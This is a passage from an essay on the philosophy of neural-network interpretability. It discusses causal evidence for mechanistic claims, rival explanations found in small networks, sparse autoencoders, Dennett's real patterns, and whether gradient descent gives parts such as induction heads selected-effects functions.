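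How often such predictions succeed depends on the evidence behind them. Joshi and colleagues rank claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. They illustrate the ranking with a model that refuses some requests.

| Evidence | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations go with refusal | An observer can decode refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
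| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on prompts like those tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | What would happen on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. In medicine they clearly are, because no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, though, so the effect of one specified change is easy to compute. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, the effect of removing a head can depend on whether later heads are free to compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

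The record of success is mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which *steering vectors*, directions researchers add to a model's activations, made models refuse requests, and other work in which concepts from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve. They also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed. In many such cases, researchers measure an average effect over some prompts and then describe it as the discovery of a mechanism.

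Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the papers' evidence allowed. This figure depends heavily on how they interpret verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can express a counterfactual claim, but admit that many researchers may use it only out of habit.

These failures count against particular readings, but also against the idea that a functional reading merely summarises behaviour. If a steering vector works on the test prompts and fails on new ones, a summary of the test results is still correct, but the failure casts doubt on the claim that the vector is the model's refusal mechanism. That claim must therefore imply something about the new prompts.

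### Many explanations of one small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that a network which handles new cases well contains a single correct explanation of its behaviour. They call this the *ur-explanation* and hold that researchers' explanations are good insofar as they match it. They borrow an argument from scientific realists, who say that accurate new predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them were far from true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that, similarly, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations layer after layer is probably close to what the network does. This supports believing explanations that predict well, but it gives little reason to expect that only one explanation will do so.

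Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. Different combinations of simpler logic gates can compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A".

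Méloux and colleagues began their first search with the network's parts. They listed every sub-network, ran each one on its own, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. Then, layer by layer, they listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations in these sub-networks. Often more than one gate fitted a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on (invented numbers). The neuron computes OR if every activation above 0.5 counts as "true", but AND if only activations above 1.5 do. The search kept a label as long as it could label the later neurons consistently with it.

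This search found 85 perfect sub-networks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 interpretations, but the larger total is the one that agrees with the average.)

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for XOR. For each, they tried different groups of neurons as the place where the network stores the algorithm's intermediate values. They kept a placement only if swapping the activations always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. The 159 placements that passed included some for each algorithm. The same kind of test distinguished X + Y from Y + Z in the network that adds digits, but here it could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

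Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if both aim to explain the same behaviour by the same strategy but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with parts, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Under 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

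Some of this is due to the task. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four inputs, so there are few chances to find that a neuron's label is wrong. Some of the 85 sub-networks presumably differ only in connections that don't affect the output. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But on a richer task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, a larger network still had 3,209 circuits that passed in its last few layers alone. Language models differ a great deal from these networks, but we would still need a reason to expect their explanations to be unique.

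### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In causal abstraction, a complicated enough translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can carry out the algorithm itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove how much such a translation can do. They use an *alignment map*, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing information. The researcher picks some of the new coordinates to stand for a variable, replaces their values with those from another input, converts all the coordinates back into activations and lets the network finish its computation.

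Their theorem is that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. It requires some further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

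Roughly, the second assumption means that a complicated map can recover the input from the activations, and therefore the value the algorithm's variable should have. The third means that the map can always convert an altered value into activations that produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps, because a proof that one exists does not show that anyone could find it. On the indirect-object task, they compared Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights to an algorithm whose one inner variable records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Only the larger models learn the task. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, however, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, with 100 per cent accuracy on test examples not used to train the map. An untrained model's weights are random, so the match evidently came mostly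 from the map, and it is hard to see what the test could have revealed about how the model identifies indirect objects.

Maps that can only rotate or reflect the activations were more informative, because they distinguished a model that had learned something from one that had not. In the 410-million-weight model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a researcher using linear maps may miss what the network does, while one using unrestricted maps can find whatever they were looking for.

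Even complex maps have limits in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on another task, which involves comparing two pairs of vectors, and one of them never did much better than 50 per cent. Further experiments suggested that this was due to their map being too small rather than the network lacking the information.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

All these searches assume that the researcher knows which units to look at. Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to find better units. It learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ and approximates each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

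x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector and fᵢ is the strength of entry i, which is zero for most entries on any given input. The autoencoder is trained to approximate accurately while using few entries. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training. They hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to see whether the approximation got better or worse. Some entries made it better, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry dictionary had nothing similar. Other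 entries made the approximation worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

Even the entries of the largest dictionary available are not basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a 49,152-entry dictionary, to see whether they were built from simpler ones. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. The pressure to use few entries helps to explain why Einstein had his own. If he comes up often enough, a single entry for him keeps the number of active entries lower than using several each time. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the entries, so it does not give a complete set of basic units either.

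If one researcher reports a component that detects Einstein and another reports components for scientists, fame and Germany, both may have described GPT-2 small accurately. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. That is sensible advice for removing a topic from a model's output. But anyone who hoped to list the parts and then ask what each is for must accept that the list depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

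### A microprocessor with a known design

It is hard to tell how misleading such methods are when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip whose design engineers understand completely. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and a close relative of it ran the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated the 6502 and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

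They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. A little under half of the transistors could each be removed with no effect, and a similar number were each needed for all three games. Some of the others were needed for only one game. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like these might be tempted to say that some of them were for *Donkey Kong*.

No transistor in the chip is for *Donkey Kong*. Transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding binary numbers, and a game may or may not depend on a particular transistor during the test. The experiment correctly identified the effects of removing transistors, but describing one as "for *Donkey Kong*" misstated its role. Someone who thinks that a transistor helps to carry a digit in addition can predict which other programs will fail without it, but the description "for *Donkey Kong*"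 is no help in predicting whether a fourth game will fail.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect. A game is stored outside the processor, so no part of the chip has to specialise in it. A network's weights contain whatever it has learned about a task, so its parts could well be much more specialised than transistors. But a researcher who removes an attention head and finds that performance drops on only one of three tasks has the same kind of evidence that Jonas and Kording had for a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

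### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a position between deflation and the belief in one true explanation. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description may allow for some exceptions. Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between ten zeros and ten ones, except for ten wrong digits. Listing the string takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule might take 50 bits, and giving the position of each exception takes about 10, so the whole description takes about 150. A string of coin tosses would almost certainly have no such shorter description.

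Dennett's best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule for each cell is simple and completely known, like the arithmetic of a neural network. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that a glider will be 100 squares away after 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way. Calculating every cell gives the same answer without using the concept of a glider, but takes far more computation.

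On this account, a deflationist is right that a person with the weights and unlimited time could work out everything a functional reading predicts. The reading can still be more than a manner of speaking, because whether a network's activations and responses to interventions have a short description is a fact about the network. Many people could look for such a description and fail to find one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat structure as compressibility, but they add that compression is not always explanation. For example, a zip file is shorter than the original document but does not make it easier to understand.

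Dennett accepts that rival patterns can both be real. In the string of digits, somebody else might prefer a rule that takes 20 bits and has 40 exceptions, for a total of 420 bits, which is a rougher description but still saves more than half. Dennett thinks the same holds for people's beliefs. Two observers could interpret the same person differently, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

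Some rival readings of a network are compatible. An entry for Einstein and separate entries for science and fame describe the same activations in more or less detail, and both can be real. OR and AND are competing labels, but both fit the neuron because its activation rises with the number of inputs that are on. The evidence supports that shared description, but not the claim that the neuron computes OR *rather than* AND. Joshi and colleagues recommend more generally that researchers say which hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish, and claim only what those hypotheses share.

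Other rival readings lead to different predictions about something nobody has tried yet, so a new experiment can decide between them. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the *Donkey Kong* transistor may look like a pattern in a record of three games, but that pattern is unlikely to hold across three hundred.

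### What narrows the choice

Readings that survive every test can still be compared by simplicity, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not pick out a single explanation in their networks. They also doubt that an account should be rejected because it has one more node than an entirely different one. Simplicity is a more useful criterion if the description of a reading includes the alignment map that translates between network and algorithm. A map with many layers takes many bits to describe, so an algorithm that fits a random network only through such a map saves few or no bits. Voita and Titov proposed a related measure for probes in 2020. Sutter and colleagues mention it among several proposals, none of which settled how complex a probe should be.

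Researchers can also restrict the map in advance, usually to linear maps. Results on trained and untrained models support this choice, but when a linear map fails, the network may still store the information in another form. An untrained network is a useful control whichever map researchers use. If random weights pass the test as easily as trained ones, passing it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

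A role that reappears when the network is retrained from a different random start is less likely to be an accident of one set of weights. Researchers have found induction heads in many separately trained models, whereas Turner and colleagues' tiny networks reached several solutions to one task. A role's failure to reappear does not refute a reading, because a part can have a role in one network that no part has in another, just as two companies can divide the same work differently. Repetition is not conclusive either, because a method that can fit anything will give the same result every time. Sutter and colleagues' most complex maps succeeded on untrained models of every size. Repetition is much better evidence when the method fails on untrained versions of the network.

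If some rival readings survive all of this, the history of training might still favour one of them, provided training kept the part because of one of its effects and not the others.

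## Whether gradient-based training selects parts for what they do

On selected-effects theories, a part's function is the effect that explains why past selection produced or kept it. If training selects the parts of a network somewhat as natural selection selected hearts for pumping, an induction head's function may be copying, and a damaged head may be failing to perform its function.

### From organs to learned parts

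Larry Wright proposed a simple definition of function in 1973. As Shea restates it in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. This definition is too broad because it counts effects that aren't functions. Shea gives the examples of a small rock that stays put in a stream because it props up a larger one, and a leaking gas hose that goes on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it.

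Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) exclude such cases by requiring that anything with a function have ancestors. For Millikan, roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists partly because they did. For Neander, an organ's function is whatever natural selection favoured organs of its type for doing in the animal's ancestors. On both definitions, a malformed heart has the function of pumping even if it cannot pump, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

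Training changes an induction head's weights in place, so the head has no ancestor from which it inherited them. People copy finished models, but each copy includes every head, useful or not, so copying cannot explain what any one head is for.

Several philosophers have extended the idea to learning within an individual's life. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), describes learning as recruitment. Suppose a bird has an internal state that usually occurs when a bitter-tasting butterfly is near. After some unpleasant meals, the state begins to make the bird turn away because it has occurred with bitter butterflies. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating them. Millikan allows the products of learning to take their functions from the mechanism that produced them. Shea points out that these functions can be very vague, since the evolved function of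 classical conditioning is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. A further difficulty for networks is that the learning mechanism is an artefact, so any functions it passes on would come from its designers.

Shea's own account can ground functions in learning without appealing to evolution. He calls an output a *stabilised function* of a system if producing it has systematically helped such systems to succeed in evolution, has contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or has helped an organism to persist. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of evolution's role. Gradient descent looks like learning from feedback in this sense. But Shea assigns stabilised functions to the outputs of whole systems, and to a component only if it counts as a system in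 its own right. On his account, predicting the next token could be a stabilised function of a language model, and an attention head would have at most a role in achieving it.

Justin Garson's generalised theory (2017) applies to components. It defines a part's function as an activity that contributed to the part's differential reproduction or *retention* within a population. His main examples come from the brain, where some synapses survive and others disappear depending on what they do, even though synapses do not reproduce. Members of the population have to affect one another's chances of reproducing or being retained, so a hard rock that outlasts the softer rocks on a beach does not acquire a function.

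With a theory of this kind, someone could argue as follows:

1. A part's function is the effect for which a process of selection produced or kept it.
2. Gradient descent is a process of selection.
3. Gradient descent produced or kept this head's weights because they make the head copy.
4. So the head's function is to copy.

Cummins would reject the definition of function, but a defender can accept his sense of the word and still argue that malfunction requires a different one.

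The definition also has to pick one effect from a chain. An induction head attends to an earlier token, which raises a logit, which usually lowers the loss. When a monkey learns to reach for a grape, Shea counts getting the grape as the stabilised function, since moving the arm contributes to learning only by way of the grape. This suggests that the head's function is to lower the loss. Neander's work on function suggests picking the effect most specific to the part instead. The choice seemed to matter in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where induction heads predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" but the text has "Potter". Millikan's account allows for both effects. Sperm are for reaching an egg, but most never do, because they seldom meet the conditions under which earlier sperm succeeded. Similarly, the head has no defect and copies as it should, but it doesn't lower the loss here because this passage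 is unlike the ones in which copying helped.

### One network and directed changes

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of descendants. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) treats natural selection as essentially a process in populations. Engineers usually train a single network and don't compare it with others that did worse.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that populations are only one way to carry out a more general process, cumulative selection. A system undergoes it if its features vary, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. His main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. If someone spins every wheel once a second, a given phrase will take about 10²⁵ years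 to appear. If each wheel stays still once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes, even with one lock and no copies.

Arthur counts gradient descent as another example of selection because the weights vary, the steps are small enough for each state to resemble the last, and weights far from a good solution have steep slopes and so change quickly. The last claim is not always true. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers that stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for some time before suddenly improving. While a network is stuck like this, its slopes are shallow and its weights change slowly, so its state is persistent by Arthur's definition even though it does the task badly. The case for selection is stronger if it rests on the loss itself, because the update rule changes each weight according to how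 that change would affect the loss.

Gradient descent may seem too directed to count as selection. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and natural selection then sorts them, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help and makes it. Arthur compares gradient descent to selective breeding, which is also directed. The comparison isn't close, since a breeder chooses among animals that already differ and does not direct the mutations. Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

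Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, give a better answer. They consider a single network that changes by blind mutation. At each step, the procedure adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss falls, it accepts the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔL, it accepts the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise restores the old weights. The number β sets how strict the test is. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, as the mutations become very small,

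average change in θ per step = −(βσ²/2) ∇L(θ)

which is the gradient descent rule with a step size η of βσ²/2. If the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the average path still runs directly downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness in the same way.

The match holds for the average over many runs, but a single run also contains noise. Take β = 20 and σ = 0.01, which gives η = 0.001. A weight with a slope of 1 moves downhill by 0.001 per step on average, while its random change per step is typically around 0.01. After 100 steps, the downhill movement and the noise have each added up to about 0.1. After 10,000 steps, if the slope stayed the same, the downhill movement would total 10 and the noise only about 1, because random changes partly cancel.

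Getting the results of selection therefore requires neither blind variation nor a population. A selected-effects theory needs the part to be as it is *because of* its effects, and that is true of both the mutation procedure and gradient descent. It remains true even if, as one could object, the two procedures reach the same result by doing different things. The mutation procedure briefly produces worse variants before the test removes them, while gradient descent replaces those trials with a calculation.

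Gradient descent separates useful changes from accidental ones better than mutation does. Mutation changes all the weights at once, and the changes are accepted or rejected together, so a useful change to one weight can carry harmful changes to others. A similar effect occurs in genes that sit close together on a chromosome. Gradient descent also changes all the weights at once, but it adjusts each one according to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

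Researchers disagree about where the variation comes from. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe an untrained network as a huge pool of random weight patterns, from which training amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. They stress that this happens only once, because the network cannot generate new variation on top of what it has learned. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) compares training to genetic programming, in which programs evolve by recombination. It proposes that after gradient steps strengthen useful features, random combinations of those features become candidates for later steps.

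If there were only one round of filtering, training would resemble a stack of ever finer sieves, which Arthur, following Neander, does not count as cumulative selection. A sieve only sorts existing beads, but training also changes the weights, so one that starts at zero can end at 0.5. The initial values still affect which functions different parts acquire. If two heads in the same layer started with identical weights, they would have identical gradients at every step, and ordinary gradient descent could never give them different functions.

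Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can. Gradient descent is more like teaching the children who are already there. The engineers decided how many attention heads the model would have, so copying doesn't explain why a given head exists, but it might explain why the head has the weights it does.

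### Dividing up a fall in the loss

For a small enough step, one can work out how much each part contributed to the improvement. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. Gradient descent changes that weight by −ηgᵢ, and a small change in a weight alters the loss by the slope times the change. Adding these up gives

fall in loss ≈ η Σᵢ gᵢ²

Because this is a sum, its terms can be grouped by component. A head with two weights, whose slopes are 0.3 and 0.4, accounts for η(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.25η of the fall. Whitelam and colleagues derive the same formula for the average fall under mutation, with βσ²/2 in place of η. Adding up a component's share over all of training would give a rough record of how much its changes helped.

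That history covers only changes to the component. A head whose weights are already ideal has slopes of zero and gets no credit for the current step, even if the model would be useless without it. Each slope also depends on the current state of the rest of the network, so the same head might get a large share of the credit late in training and almost none early on.

The shares no longer add up to the total when the steps are large. They also depend on how the engineers express the weights. If they store a weight w as 10u and train u instead, the slope for u is ten times the slope for w, and its squared slope is a hundred times as large. This changes the training itself, because w then moves a hundred times as far at each step.

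The formula also doesn't show which of a part's effects accounts for its share. It assigns a number to a set of weights, and that number is the same whether researchers describe the head as copying tokens, continuing lists or finding names. To learn which effect lowered the loss, they have to look at what the head did on the training examples and what would have happened if it had done something else.

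### Two weights with identical inputs

Even a complete record of training can leave this question open. Consider a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It learns from pictures, with x₁ reporting stripes and x₂ reporting grass, and every training picture shows a zebra on grass. Both inputs are therefore always 1, and the target is always 1. The loss is half the squared error:

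L = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

The slope is −(1 − w₁ − w₂) for both weights, so they always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Training stops when they add up to 1. Starting from (0, 0), they reach (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.4, 0), they reach (0.7, 0.3), because their difference stays at 0.4.

| Start | End | Change due to training | Output for stripes only | Output for grass only |
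|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 to each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | +0.3 to each | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The model that started at (0.4, 0) depends more on stripes than on grass. This is a fact about causal roles, and intervening on the model's inputs would show it. But the extra 0.4 was there before training began, and at every step the two weights had equal slopes and contributed equally to the fall in loss. The stripes weight ended higher, at 0.7, because of an accident of initialisation, not because training selected for stripes over grass.

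Sober distinguishes selection *of* objects from selection *for* properties. In his example, balls of different sizes fall through a toy's layers, which have smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but selection for small size, because the balls get through due to their size rather than their colour. On selected-effects theories, functions depend on what there was selection for.

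The toy is an easy case because colour has no effect on how the balls fall. In the zebra model, both inputs helped to produce the output. Training selected for weights that add up to 1 and did not favour reading stripes over reading grass. The history therefore supports saying that the model learned to respond to stripes and grass together, but not that it was *for* detecting one of them. Adding pictures of zebras on bare ground would change this. In those pictures, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the target is 1, so w₁ has to be 1 by itself. Training on both kinds of picture ends at weights of (1, 0) from any starting point.

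*Weight decay*, which engineers often add to training, removes the effect of the starting point in another way. It adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ is a small number, so every step also pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The pull is stronger on the larger weight, so the difference between the two gradually disappears. With λ = 0.01, both starting points lead to about (0.4975, 0.4975).

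The difference between the two weights can take a long time to shrink. If η is 0.1, it falls by a thousandth per step and needs nearly 700 steps to halve, while the prediction error at first falls by about a fifth per step. After 50 steps the model predicts about as well as it ever will, but a starting difference of 0.4 is still about 0.38. The even split also depends on the choice of penalty. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values would pull two positive weights down equally and leave their difference unchanged. Neither penalty gives any reason to say that the model is for detecting stripes.

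Weight decay matters more to whether training *keeps* a weight because of its effects. Without decay, a trained weight stays where it is because nothing moves it, and so does a weight that never affected the output. With decay, every weight would shrink toward zero unless its effect on the predictions kept pushing it back. At (0.4975, 0.4975), decay pulls each weight toward zero by 0.01 × 0.4975, or about 0.005, and the remaining prediction error pushes it back equally. This case fits well with Garson's condition that a part's activity should explain its retention. The condition also covers the 0.4 that came from chance. Natural selection also retains mutations that arose by chance, so a weight's chance origin need not prevent it from acquiring a function.

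### How induction heads form

Timing provided the first evidence for the claim that training gave an induction head its weights because they make it copy. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training. In the same period, models with at least two layers become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curve has a bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, show no such change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one. With this change, one-layer models improved in the same way, and larger models improved earlier.

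These results link the heads to a fall in the loss but do not show which caused the other, because other useful parts might form at the same time, and the altered architecture could help those too.

Singh and colleagues studied the process in a simpler setting, where they could control it. Their transformers had no MLPs and two layers of attention heads, with eight heads in the second layer. Each sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of the same character as one of the first two. The network had to label the third image. Because the labels were random in every sequence, it could do well only by finding the matching image and copying its label.

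The networks first learned to limit their answers to the two labels in the sequence, out of five possible labels, which gave them 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, the loss fell suddenly, the second-layer heads began to attend to the right label, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The networks also did well on characters and pairs of labels that were not in the training data. It is hard to see what else a head could have done in this task to lower the loss so much, so the claim that training shaped the heads for matching and copying has good support.

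An induction head needs information from a previous-token head, and Singh and colleagues presume that neither is useful without the other. If so, the plateau raises the question of how training could begin to favour either. Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a and b are the strengths of the two heads, and the target is 1. The slope of the loss ½(1 − ab)² with respect to a is −b(1 − ab), which is zero when b is zero. With a learning rate of η, a step lowers the loss by about 0.0002η when a and b are both 0.01, and by about 0.25η, more than a thousand times as much, when both are 0.7. Small random starting values let the process begin, and it speeds up as each head makes the other more useful. Training then favours each head for what it does together with the other, as natural selection presumably favoured lenses in animals that already had something like a retina.

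Singh and colleagues studied the training process by *clamping*, or fixing chosen activations throughout training to see how the rest of the network develops. They identified three subcircuits that develop gradually and whose interaction may produce the sudden fall in the loss. One of these copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers often assumed was easy. Clamping is better evidence about selection than ablation of a finished model, because it intervenes on the history that a selected-effects function depends on.

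Identifying a head's present causal role and identifying its selected effect require different experiments, as the second-layer heads show. All eight developed some induction-like behaviour. Removing the strongest, Head 3, from the trained network lowered performance by only one or two percentage points, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. But when Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, though more slowly than the full set did. Copying by any of them could lower the loss, so training could have shaped a head for copying even if the finished network no longer needs it.

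Head 3 was also the quickest to learn when it worked alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to lower the loss, which would explain why this one became the strongest. Head 1 fits this explanation less well, because it emerged second in the full network but was among the slowest alone, perhaps because Head 3's presence helped it. Training explains why the network has heads that copy, but the random starting weights explain much of why a particular head does so, as with the 0.7 in the zebra model.

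Heads in one layer also look like a population in Garson's sense. They share one error, so when one head removes most of it, the slopes for the others shrink. But the runs with one active head are awkward for his theory. The lone head had no other second-layer heads to compete with, yet gradient descent gave it the same ability for what seems to be the same reason. It would be strange if Head 3 had a function and the lone head didn't, just because Head 3 had weaker heads to compete with. Garson could look for a population among the weights inside the head. Otherwise, it seems better to treat training as learning from feedback, as Shea does, and to extend Shea's account from whole systems to their parts.

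In language models, the evidence for selection is weaker, because many kinds of pattern matching reduce the loss on ordinary text and a head that copies may do other useful things. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports fewer induction heads, which is some evidence that copying matters. A more direct test would prevent a head's copying from affecting the loss during training, leave its other effects alone, and check whether copying heads still appeared.

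### A network made by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This *Swampman* walks and talks as Davidson did but has no past. A network could arise similarly if its random starting weights happened to match a trained model's. This would never happen in practice for a large model, since random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years to find even 23 letters. In the zebra model, it requires only that two weights start near 0.7 and 0.3.

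A language model whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would have an induction head that attends and copies exactly as the trained one does. Every ablation and patching experiment would give the same result, and on Cummins's account all its parts would have the same functions. On a selected-effects theory they would have no functions, because no process selected them for anything. Many people find this hard to accept. On that theory, studying the weights and activations alone also cannot establish what a head is for.

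Defenders can reply that other properties also depend on history. A perfectly forged banknote is still a forgery, even if no examination reveals it. Millikan also does not intend her theory to summarize how people use the word "function", so she can accept a surprising conclusion about a case that never occurs.

Shea argues that the verdict is right. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. When they see a grape, one reaches for it and the other reaches 15 degrees to its right. Shea thinks nothing yet makes one reach a success and the other a failure, though it is natural to say that only the first monkey gets it right. Once the monkeys have lived for a while, reaching for grapes helps explain why the first monkey is alive and still reaches that way, and the same is not true of the second. Similarly, suppose chance produces one network that continues repeated sequences correctly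 and another that always predicts the token after the right one. The second would make a poor language model, but nobody has trained either network to be one, so by the same reasoning neither is yet succeeding or failing.

This reply works for malfunction. It does not show that researchers must appeal to a head's history to say that it copies or that it supplies a name to later layers, because those claims are about causal roles. The network made by chance counts against selected-effects theories only if they claim to cover every functional statement about a network.

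Shea's theory has odder consequences for networks than for monkeys. His chance-made monkeys soon acquire functions by living and learning. A model deployed with fixed weights neither learns from its successes nor has to keep itself alive, so one made by chance could answer questions for years without acquiring a stabilised function. Further training might not help either. A zebra model that starts at exactly (0.7, 0.3) has no error on the training pictures and zero gradient, so a million steps of gradient descent would leave it unchanged. If training included weight decay, the decay would pull both weights towards zero, and their effect on the error would counteract it. After a while, that effect would explain why the weights had not shrunk to zero, and they could then count as having a function under the theory. Whether the weights ever acquired a function would therefore depend on whether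 an engineer had set the weight-decay coefficient, λ, to zero.

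## Structures that training produces as side effects or leaves unused

Some parts of a trained network probably have no selected-effects function, because training did not produce or keep them for anything they do, yet they look as purposeful as the rest. Biologists have the same problem with organisms and have argued for decades about how common such parts are.

### Spandrels

A round dome that rests on four arches leaves a curved triangle of wall wherever two arches meet. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, these triangles are covered in mosaics. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, argued that the triangles are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, and that the artists used a space that was already there. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles to hold them. Biologists now use the word "spandrel"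 for a trait that arises as a by-product of something else, as the human chin may have.

Gould and Lewontin criticised a habit they called the adaptationist programme. An adaptationist divides an organism into separate traits and proposes a use for each. If a trait seems badly suited to its supposed use, the adaptationist explains the flaw as a compromise with some other need, so the imperfection becomes an adaptation too. Each explanation may be plausible, but it is hard to think of an observation that would count against all of them. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould says their paper attacked the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

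Gould and Lewontin complained that when a trait doesn't seem to serve one purpose, biologists propose another. People who study networks can easily do the same. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small hinder the task, and Wang and colleagues guess that they help the model to hedge. That may be true, but it explains the heads by proposing a second need.

Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that builders had several ways of filling the corners under a dome, so the triangular shape they used was partly a choice. Something similar can happen in a transformer. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. Some attention therefore goes to positions that aren't useful, as a side effect of the design. Training might still favour one of these positions over another, for example if attending there does less harm.

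### Looking only at the finished network

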